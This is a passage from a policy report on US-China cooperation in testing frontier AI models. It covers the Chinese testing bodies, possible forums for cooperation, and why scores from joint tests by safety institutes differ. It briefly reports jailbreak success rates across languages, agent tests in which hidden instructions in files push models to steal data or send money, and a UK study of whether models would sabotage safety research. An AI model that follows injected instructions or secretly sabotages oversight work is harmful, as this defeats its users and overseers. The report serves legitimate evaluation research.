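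In June 2025 CnAISDA did not test models and appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. The follow-up article found much the same later that year, and nothing public shows that it has begun testing since. Asia Society wrote in 2026 that the network does not test models, but its source was the Carnegie study, so it adds no independent evidence. Lee and Hedlin wrote in October 2026 that China still had no central, specialised body equivalent to CAISI, which makes a major change unlikely but does not rule out a small testing programme.

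The institutions that do the testing also have other jobs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to American and British practice. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, along with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. It used Inspect, the British institute's software for running evaluations. But according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the laboratory exists mainly to support China's AI industry and make technical advances. American officials might fear that anything it learned about drawing out models' abilities would also help it build better models.

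CAICT is closer to the state. Its Fangsheng platform tests models for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", and one benchmark apparently checks whether a model's answers include appeals for rights. CAICT can also influence companies through its leading role in an industry alliance. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's members tested for a range of risks, from outputs that might harm China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, but that the quality of this testing was sometimes unclear.

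The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs, works at the city level and appears to evaluate Chinese models. Zeng is also listed among CnAISDA's leaders and has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Asia Society treats his possible inclusion in the Chinese delegation as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side.

None of these institutes can compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, open its internal records or change anything. The Cyberspace Administration, whose tests companies must pass before release, has much more power, and its work feeds into a party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. But the agency focuses on content, which fits its director's other job as a deputy head of the party's propaganda department.

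That may be changing. Lee and Hedlin report that the Cyberspace Administration recently began to require safety tests, controls on model behaviour, and protection against system vulnerabilities and loss of control. The government has also sent officials from the agency and the planning commission to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. If the new rules lead to serious tests, the two countries' pre-release checks will differ less. Even then, the Cyberspace Administration would need outside specialists to judge many of the results.

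China's negotiators face a similar problem. The foreign ministry can discuss principles abroad, but it lacks the rank to direct regulators and the expertise to assess models. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade and has allies in the planning commission, but the Cyberspace Administration answers to a separate party commission.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Runs tests for dangerous abilities | CAISI (unclassified); the NSA and other security agencies (hacking, classified); the Energy Department (nuclear and radiological risks, classified) | Shanghai AI Laboratory; CAICT; Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; apparently the Beijing Institute |
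| Sees closed models before release | The same agencies, if the developer agrees | The Cyberspace Administration, by law, mainly to check content; research institutes only if the developer agrees |
| Can delay a release | No agency has the formal power | The Cyberspace Administration, by withholding registration |
| Can sign for the state | The President, or Bessent on his instructions | The top leadership, or He Lifeng on its instructions |

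### Three ways to pair them

Bessent and He already link the two governments and can produce political agreements quickly. After they met in New York on 20 September, the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump and Xi adopted an alert channel within days. Bessent and He could also authorise testers to meet and decide what they may share.

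It is less suited to judging whether a test is any good, or to carrying out a promise about testing. If He promised that Chinese developers would run a particular test, the Cyberspace Administration or another regulator would have to enforce it. The same promise from Bessent would depend on American developers' consent. Even the alert channel has this weakness, because no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government.

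The governments could send their specialised agencies instead, but these have different powers and expertise. CAISI knows how to test for dangerous abilities but cannot delay a release, while the Cyberspace Administration can delay a release but mostly knows about content. The choice of agency also affects what the talks are about. The State Department's arms control bureau would be a natural choice for talks about strategic stability, but Asia Society thinks an arms control framework may not work for talks about testing and releasing commercial products.

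A technical pairing would match CAISI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, the two institutions that IAPS recommends for exchanges on evaluation. They could run parallel tests, using common software such as Inspect to run each test in the same way. Singapore has already worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on adversarial testing. An American agency would find it difficult to work with the academy because Washington added it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, in March 2025. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers notes that its limits are unclear on a technical subject like AI and expects it to discourage such contact.

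The testers would have little to exchange on closed models. CAISI has access to American ones by agreement with their developers, who would presumably have to approve any sharing with China. The Chinese institutes cannot demand access. Neither side could promise that a bad result would delay a release. This pairing therefore suits work on published methods and open-weight models, and even for that CAISI would need permission from more senior officials. According to Asia Society, American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists.

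Developers could also talk to one another directly. They know their own models best and can delay a release, which no American agency can do. They could discuss a framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, which sorts models into those that are safe to publish in full, those that need staged or restricted release, and those that the developer should hold back pending review. American companies could compare this with their own release rules without revealing much about their models. But developers have a commercial interest in good results, and no company can speak for its government.

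Experts outside government can meet with less political risk than officials can. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists, Yao and others have signed joint statements on red lines for AI. Such meetings can reveal shared concerns and let specialists who may later advise their governments get to know each other. The experts may also stay in contact when an administration changes, which officials often cannot do.

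CnAISDA fits this role better than that of a testing agency. Its members have good access to officials, and the foreign ministry relies on Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance for expertise it lacks. That closeness also makes it hard for Americans to tell whether a Chinese expert is giving a personal opinion or testing a government position. Information might not reach American officials as easily, because they have dealt so little with the Chinese specialists. Someone in Washington would have to be assigned to listen, and CAISI's changes of leadership make it hard to say who. In any case, the experts could not provide unreleased models or commit anyone to act on a result.

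The pairings can work together. Asia Society expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years, in which diplomats and security officials supervise technical channels between expert bodies. Bessent and He could authorise an exercise, and CAISI and a Chinese institute could run it. Asia Society also hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members. Beijing would then have to favour some members over others, which it avoided when it made CnAISDA a network. Naming one institute for a single exercise would be easier, because it would give American testers a partner without deciding which institute leads in China.

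## Deciding on a forum while China is outside the Network

Once both governments have chosen their testers, the testers need somewhere to meet. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ("the Network") is an existing body for comparing ways of testing advanced AI. The United States helped found it in 2024 and is still a member of the Network, which has since been renamed, but China has never joined.

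### How the Network began

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, China signed a declaration supporting "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Ten countries and the European Union began to build such a network without China on 21 May 2024, when they signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science at the AI summit in Seoul. They agreed to link their publicly backed institutes and share research, including details of models they had studied.

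*Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests* (Landi, 2024) lists the signatories as Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China did not join the online leaders' meeting that approved the statement, but its officials attended the wider summit, and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed separate safety commitments for companies.

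The United States chaired the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The Network had ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy, which had signed, took part only through the EU. Shortly before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that the Network had no secretariat and no formal procedure for deciding who could join. China therefore had no formal route to membership, although no written rule excluded it.

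The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised little on testing. In their *Mission Statement* (2024), they "plan to work towards building common best practices" for testing advanced systems. This work "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic tests "as appropriate". They also plan to develop shared approaches to interpreting tests. A member could therefore attend every meeting without sharing its results, and the statement includes no call for members to accept each other's findings. The members also promise to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development", which, read literally, includes China.

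In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from the digital-policy project CADE, interprets it as a move away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks.

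The new name also suits Washington. The Commerce Department had already removed "safety" from CAISI's name, and in May 2026 NIST did the same for its consortium of outside organisations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The British announcement does not mention American preferences, so it is only a reasonable guess that they influenced the change. The new name might make it slightly easier to work with China, since testers can agree on how to measure an ability without agreeing on how dangerous it is.

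### Whether China has taken part

China was still outside the Network when it met in Seoul in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the account of that meeting by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the same ten members as in 2024. The United States remains active, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents practices that the members agree on for automated tests.

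Some Chinese experts have attended meetings as individuals. DigiChina reports that they joined some of the San Francisco meetings, though China was not a formal member. Two months earlier, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said officials were still working out which scientists might come.

The British accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings mention researchers, companies and civil society organisations but no Chinese guest or observer. They do not name everyone who attended, so individual Chinese researchers may have been there. Neither the Chinese government nor CnAISDA is known to have attended a session in any capacity.

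### Why China is outside

Nobody involved has published a full explanation of why China is outside the Network, and DigiChina calls the back story unclear. China had no national institute when the Network began, which may have made it easier to leave out at first, although Kenya and Australia had none either and were both invited. Elmgren and Guest, in *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?*, attribute the lack of an institute partly to rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai and partly to appearances, because Chinese leaders might not have wanted to copy an idea associated with Britain and the United States. The lack of an institute cannot explain why China is still outside, because CnAISDA has existed since February 2025 and the membership list had not changed 17 months later.

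Fear of exclusion may also help explain why China had no institute. Elmgren and Guest point out that Beijing would have been embarrassed if it had created one on a Western model to join a Western-led group and then been refused.

Network members may have doubted that a Chinese body could be independent of the state, though there is little direct evidence that they did. DigiChina notes that the state supervises all of CnAISDA's member institutions. But several of the Network's own members, including CAISI, are government offices, so closeness to a government cannot be the whole objection. A more plausible worry is that information given to a Chinese institute would reach the armed forces. Singer and colleagues found that one CnAISDA member, the industry ministry's centre for industrial development, also offers testing services to the military industry.

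The evidence for American opposition is stronger but circumstantial, and there is no public record of an American veto. The Commerce and State Departments convened the San Francisco meeting, and Elmgren and Guest report that China was not invited. They add that some American officials had reportedly opposed its presence at Bletchley. In a recorded message to the meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road", TIME reported. But Schumer did not speak for the administration, and Raimondo's remark about scientists suggests that her department objected more to official Chinese membership than to contact with Chinese experts.

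Beijing may also have preferred to stay out. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), an opinion article in China Daily, describes the absence as a way for China to distance itself from "Global West-centric efforts" to set norms. Li and Li point to the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, which supports the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI, and to a Chinese-led resolution on AI that more than 140 countries backed. They also insist that others must not exclude China, which fits poorly with the idea that it stayed away by choice.

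China's behaviour also supports this. Beijing seems to prefer the UN, but it has still sought a seat elsewhere. Its officials went to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and Singer and colleagues take the creation of CnAISDA as a sign that Beijing will engage outside the UN.

The most likely explanation for China's absence from the Network in 2024 is that the American hosts did not want it as a member and that China, which had no institute, was in a weak position to ask. Now that China has an institute, CnAISDA, political reluctance on one or both sides explains more of its absence. It is not publicly known whether Beijing has ever asked to join.

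### The argument over admission

The Network aims to make tests comparable across borders, but a common method developed without one of the two leading AI countries would be incomplete. Adan and colleagues add that wider membership would make national safety standards less likely to diverge and might reveal dangers that current members have overlooked. Chinese testers also have tools to contribute, including two from the Shanghai AI Laboratory: OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a safety test that includes requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

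Some of this is possible without membership. The Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026 and published it, so a tester in Shanghai can already read its advice on choosing tests and drawing out a model's abilities. But that tester cannot object to a draft, explain why a method works badly on models trained mainly in Chinese, or take part in a joint exercise. Chinese institutes would also have less reason to use guidance they did not help write.

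The main argument against admission is that information could leak. Adan and colleagues worry about leaks of elicitation techniques and of design details that an institute may learn while testing a model. Developers might stop volunteering models for testing if they knew the results would be shared more widely. Some results also concern national security, and Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for such tests may be best shared only among countries that already exchange intelligence.

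Members might also speak less freely. Testers learn a lot from each other's failures, such as a danger a test missed or a safeguard a simple trick defeated. An American tester would probably hesitate to describe these in front of someone whose institute answers to the Chinese state.

The Network already faces these problems among its current members. Adan and colleagues advised companies against sharing unreleased models or sensitive technical details with the whole group, partly because some members have weaker cybersecurity than the American and British institutes. Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but practise "selective disclosure", withholding dangerous data and ways around safeguards. If a session followed that rule strictly, a Chinese tester who attended would learn little that could do harm.

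The political risk is harder to manage. If the United States left because China had joined, the Network would lose the institute with the closest contact with America's leading developers, and its common methods would still be incomplete.

### Partial membership

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associates would join working groups and see some of the material but would not vote. Observers, which could be companies, universities or individual experts as well as governments, would contribute to particular projects.

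China could be an associate under this plan. Britain did something similar at Bletchley, where it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. The Network could instead leave the Chinese government out and admit institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT as observers.

Associate status might satisfy neither China nor its American critics. China would rank below Kenya in a body about frontier AI, and Elmgren and Guest think it wanted to avoid that kind of embarrassment. American critics would still see a Chinese official taking part in meetings. Observer status for a laboratory would be easier for both sides to accept, but the laboratory could not speak for its government.

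Separate technical sessions avoid the question of rank. Adan and colleagues suggest working groups that last only as long as one project, which they think Chinese research institutions could join more easily than they could join the Network. If the work went badly, it would end with the project, and the members would know more when they next considered a Chinese request. The group could start with material that Adan and colleagues consider low-risk to share, such as evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident, and views on which models need testing.

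The Network also tends to meet alongside large research conferences (NeurIPS in 2025 and the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026). It could add an open day for invited Chinese specialists and keep its members' meeting closed. Britain, as coordinator, could propose this, but going ahead without American agreement would be unwise.

### Other places to meet

The two countries do not have to wait for the Network. The table compares it with four alternatives. The columns on Washington's and Beijing's views are judgements based on what each has said and done.

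| Forum | Who takes part | Who could run tests | Washington's likely view | Beijing's likely view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network, with a limited role for China | Nine countries and the EU, plus Chinese guests | Several national institutes, including the American and British ones | Wary; scientists easier to accept than officials | Interested, but sensitive about rank |
| Bilateral channel | The United States and China | CAISI and one or more Chinese institutes, if their governments assign them | Acceptable while it feels ahead | Acceptable |
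| Meetings in Singapore | Whoever both sides agree to invite | Both sides' testers, with Singapore's institute as a third | Probably acceptable for technical work | Probably acceptable for technical work |
| United Nations bodies | Potentially all 193 member states | No testers of their own | Uncertain | Strongly favoured in principle |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and the countries that join it | No known testers of its own; China could lend some | Very unlikely to take part | Strongly favoured |

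The bilateral channel needs the fewest people to agree, but Washington's support for it may depend on the United States staying ahead in AI. In May 2026 Bessent told CNBC that the two countries could have such talks "because we are in the lead", and doubted that they would take place if China were that far ahead (Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*). If Chinese models caught up, American officials might become less willing to talk about testing, even though they would have more to learn.

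It also lacks a permanent technical team. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff even the channel for incident alerts. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare experience as models change, and could discuss evaluation methods and expectations for testing before release. The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They could use the plan to give such a group a mandate that would survive a change of officials.

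A forum with only two parties has no third country to help when their results differ. Singapore is well placed to help because it belongs to the Network, has its own institute and has already worked with a Chinese laboratory on adversarial testing. If American and Chinese testers got different scores from the same open-weight model, Singapore's institute could run both tests and look for the reason.

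A third country would also make it easier for experts to attend. Xiao says direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become more limited, and wants meetings online or in third countries where they can disagree openly without risking political trouble or problems travelling later. But a host cannot authorise anyone to share a method or act on a result. Singapore would also have to keep what it learned from Network colleagues separate from what it discussed with Chinese participants, and convince both groups that it was doing so.

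The UN has the broadest membership but is furthest from testing. Its Scientific Panel on AI has 40 researchers from different regions and published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI opened in Geneva. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that the Panel gathers evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers; neither tests models. Finlay also argues that science needs publication and open challenge, which would be difficult for a test that shows exactly how a model attacks a network.

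Her proposal to link the Panel with the Network's institutes could still help. The Panel could discuss what testers should measure while the institutes kept dangerous details private. Chinese scientists could then influence the methods without China joining the Network. Progress would probably be slow, and the two rivals would have to share the agenda with many countries that have more pressing concerns about AI.

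China's World AI Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai, is the least promising place for joint work with Americans. Xiao acknowledges that some in Washington see it as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. American testers who worked there would appear to be endorsing a rival institution. The organisation could still affect the Network. If it issued its own testing guidance, developers might face two competing sets of methods.

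The two governments could authorise a working group through the bilateral channel, hold its meetings in Singapore, and use the Network's published guidance as a starting text. Nobody would have to vote on admitting China first. Beijing might object to starting from a document it did not help write, so the group could compare the guidance with the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 and identify where the two would lead a tester to different conclusions.

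## Making methods comparable

Two honest and competent testers can get different scores from the same model. American and Chinese officials who did not know this might mistake an ordinary difference for cheating, or dismiss real cheating as normal variation. The Network's members have run three joint exercises since 2024, and their reports describe in some detail what made scores differ.

### Why scores differ

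The choice of tasks can affect a test's result more than anything else. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes hacking tests that Network members ran in 2025. One model succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on Intercode, a set of 79 puzzles, but in only about a tenth on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level ones. Testers who used only Intercode would therefore rate the model a much more capable hacker than testers who used only Cybench.

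Translation can change what a prompt tests. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin* ("copy"), which sounds more innocent and changed the response. Local law can have the same effect. Canadian graders pointed out that asking for the text of *The Waste Land* no longer tests whether a model respects copyright, because the copyright has expired in Canada. American and Chinese testers would encounter many more such cases, especially over political speech.

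Prompts and tools also affect the score. One tester may just ask the question, while another adds worked examples and tells the model to reason step by step. In the hacking tests, the testers removed the tool for running Python programs. The models usually found another way to run them, but on Intercode one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other used 120 times as many. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. A tight token limit would have turned some of those successes into failures.

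The number of attempts matters because a model chooses its words partly at random. Over ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model solved 45 of them on some attempts and failed on others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. A tester who averages the attempts will report a success rate of about 20%. If the tester instead counts the task as solved when any of ten attempts works, the chance of recording a success is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The average describes how reliable the model is, while the 89% figure is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve.

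Testers also limit how long a model may work. If a model needs 200,000 tokens to solve a puzzle, a tester who stops it at 100,000 will record a failure. Time limits are harder to compare than token limits, because the same model takes fewer steps in an hour on slow computers than on fast ones.

Sampling settings control how random a model's word choices are. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes less likely words more common. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. This may be because they had given Model F two other settings that limit randomness. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and so does *International joint testing exercise*, the summary on UK AISI's website. A second team that relied on the summary would expect temperature to affect the wrong model.

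How a model is hosted can affect test results even when two testers use the same published model. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half that at 8 bits, so a tester may well rent a compressed version, which can give slightly different answers. Faults in the test setup can also affect results. In one Intercode task, the model had to download a file that opened normally in a web browser, but the test machine could not find the website, and both models failed all ten attempts.

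Finally, the grader affects the score. Testers often use a second model to grade answers because people are slow and expensive. In the multilingual exercise, Japanese graders judged 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, but the automatic grader caught only 41 of them. The same answers had a failure rate of about 20% or 10%, depending on the grader. Human graders also disagree with each other. When a model explained in English and French how somebody might disable copyright protection, the English grader thought the answer was too vague to be useful, while the French grader thought a reader could act on a very similar answer.

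These problems multiply when testers examine agents, which use tools and take many steps, instead of chatbots. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that broadening a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variance.

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's first exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule). Their technical staff met weekly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results before its first meeting.

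One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'.

The teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning, and that their software picked out the final answer in different ways. Software can mark a correct answer wrong if it looks for the answer in the wrong place. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

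The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, arose instead because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. Britain and Singapore gave basic instructions, although Singapore added four examples. The Americans asked the model to reason and spent longer writing detailed instructions. The model's F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, was 82.7% in the American test, 77.5% in Singapore's and 73.3% in Britain's.

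The difference was not caused by a mistake, so the institutes reported a range of scores for different amounts of effort spent on prompts. Rivals testing for a dangerous ability should pay most attention to the top of such a range, because a capable attacker will also put effort into prompts.

Only the Americans ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test may have understated its abilities in other languages.

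The Network concluded that testers should agree beforehand on their methods, perhaps by registering a written plan, and on how to report negative results. It acknowledged that the two English-language benchmarks were probably too easy for current models. The pilot therefore provides good evidence about how testers can cooperate but little about dangerous abilities.

Three friendly institutes had to exchange code and full logs to find out why their scores on GSM8K differed by up to 6.5 points. If American and Chinese testers had found the same gap and exchanged only final scores, they would probably have suspected each other.

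### Ten languages in February 2025

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is not listed. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of the Network's exercises, notes its absence only from the third exercise, so it may have taken part in a separate cybersecurity evaluation that ran alongside the second.

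The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its rules. From these they produced more than 6,000 translations, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and each institute graded the answers in the languages its staff knew.

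On average, the graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, and the safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. The Japanese team found that 63.7% of jailbreaking attacks on one model succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%.

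The automatic grader's verdict differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The Japanese team reports that human graders could see the automatic grader's verdict, which may have influenced theirs, so the real disagreement may have been larger.

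The models also did not always answer in the language of the question. Vij and colleagues report that 62% of the answers in one of the Japanese tests were in English, so a score for "safety in Japanese" partly measured safety in English.

Most results came from a single run. Singapore repeated the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and judged the results consistent enough. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups, which makes this the part of the exercise closest to parallel testing.

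The report recommends adapting prompts to each culture, giving graders clearer rules for borderline answers, hiding the automatic verdict from them, and repeating every test. With China outside the Network, Australia supplied the Mandarin graders, who found the safeguards weak against several kinds of attack.

### AI agents in July 2025

The same nine members published the third exercise in July 2025. The United States did not take part, although it attended the Vancouver meeting where the Network presented the results, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. UK AISI calls the exercise the largest the members have run.

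Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. These were the languages listed earlier, without Cantonese and Malay but with Hindi added. The models worked with simulated tools, such as a fake email program. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal. In others, the request was harmless, but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data or send money. In a third group, the model could cause harm by accident, for example because two contacts had the same name.

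The closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the open-weight one about 23%. These figures reflect both safety and skill. A model failed if it carried out a crime, refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, couldn't use the tools. Lack of skill could also raise a model's score. Canadian graders found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, apparently because the models were worse at following them in Farsi. The graders expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

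Two automatic graders gave different grades from human graders on about 23% and 28% of the answers. They were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so American and Chinese testers could not correct for the error by adjusting every language's results in the same direction. The human-graded figures are also slightly inconsistent. The Canadian section gives the closed model's English pass rate as 57.1%, while the French section gives 60%. The difference is four or five answers out of 156, perhaps because the teams treated unclear cases differently.

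Britain led the cybersecurity part. The British institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. In the standard set-up, each model had ten attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, because it was repeating itself rather than nearing a solution. Ten attempts gave little more certainty than five. Across both benchmarks, neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool had a statistically significant effect on success.

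That seems to contradict the pilot, in which differences in prompts and effort accompanied a gap of more than nine points. But Seah and colleagues tried only two alternative prompts on two models, and their margins of error were wide. Better prompts may also do little for a model that lacks the skill. The safest conclusion is that testers cannot know in advance which settings will matter, so they should try several on a small sample before starting the full test, as the report recommends.

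Faults in the test were a bigger problem than the testers expected. The instructions for one puzzle named the wrong file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with files, machines or connections in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Capable models might have worked around many of these faults, but a broken test makes a model look less dangerous than it is, so the report advises testers to check that every task can be solved.

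The three "joint" exercises divided the work very differently. In the pilot, several institutes ran the same test and published their scores side by side. In most of the later work, one institute ran the models while the others translated, graded or analysed, and the hacking results are broken down mainly by model rather than by institute. The later exercises therefore provide much evidence about grading and settings but less about how closely independent testers agree, which is what the United States and China would most need to know.

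The cybersecurity part of the exercise is an example of useful cooperation without direct contact. The testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had published, although the Americans took no part.

The November 2026 study of exercises by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science found no published exercise after this one. The members have worked on common guidance instead, and NIST says their preliminary consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, including its draft practices for automated benchmarks. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) covers only automated tests of large language models. Tests that depend on people, such as trials of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, will need separate rules.

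### The American and British tests of closed models

Among allies, the American and British institutes cooperate most closely. They have examined closed models before release with the developers' consent, including OpenAI's o1. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the British institute's evaluation, published on 18 December 2024, and an OpenAI article about its work with both institutes.

Neither institute is known to have said that it accepted the other's findings in place of its own tests or repeated the other's tests to check them. The work is therefore a precedent for joint testing but not for mutual recognition. If close allies with access to the same companies have not publicly gone beyond joint testing, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to start with mutual recognition.

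Even a trusted tester may have more access to one model than to another. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. The British testers could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A model's reasoning may show that it suspected a test, or that it considered sabotage and decided against it. The testers could therefore have much better evidence about one model than about another, even if both behaved equally well.

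### A minimum test record

Most of these problems would be easier to find if testers filled in a common record. The one below has eleven fields based on lessons from the exercises. The last column is a judgement about what American and Chinese testers could exchange without giving away much of value.

| Field | What the tester writes down | Could rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The ability or safeguard under test, and what counts as a pass | Yes |
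| Model | Exact version, a digital fingerprint of its files, and any compression | Yes for open-weight models; for closed ones, only what the developer allows |
| Access | Whether safeguards were on, and whether the tester could read the model's reasoning | Usually, though the developer of a closed model may object |
| Tasks | Source, version, number, language, translations and corrections | Yes for public tasks; only a general description of dangerous or secret ones |
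| Prompts and extra training | Full instructions, worked examples and any training done for the test | Yes for ordinary prompts; no for techniques that bring out a dangerous skill |
| Tools and machines | Software, files, internet access, hosting and known faults | Mostly, leaving out details of secure government systems |
| Attempts | Number per task, and whether the score is an average or counts any success | Yes |
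| Limits | Tokens, time, and the length of answers and tool outputs | Yes |
| Sampling | Temperature and other settings for randomness | Yes |
| Grading | Rules, automatic grader and its prompt, human graders' languages, and how often graders disagreed | Mostly, but not answer keys that contain dangerous information |
| Results and logs | Every run, including excluded ones, with margins of error and reasons for exclusions | Totals and exclusions, yes; full logs only for harmless tasks |

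The Network's public reports would not meet this standard. The report on the second exercise lists the two models tested but does not match them to their scores, and the report on the third does not name its models at all. Members presumably know which models were used, but an outside team could not repeat the work. Rivals would have to disclose the names, at least to each other.

The fields for attempts, limits and sampling should be the easiest to share. They take almost no effort to disclose, and a list of sampling temperatures will not help anybody build a weapon. But a wrong setting can change a result, as the token limits did in the pilot. Officials who are not ready to discuss anything else could start by exchanging the settings they use on a public benchmark.

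Tasks and prompts are harder to share, and there are reasons besides safety to keep them private. CAISI and the American company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that can be used for good or harm. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says the questions had to be new to models because models learn widely distributed tests. He gives this as a reason for governments to have their own tests.

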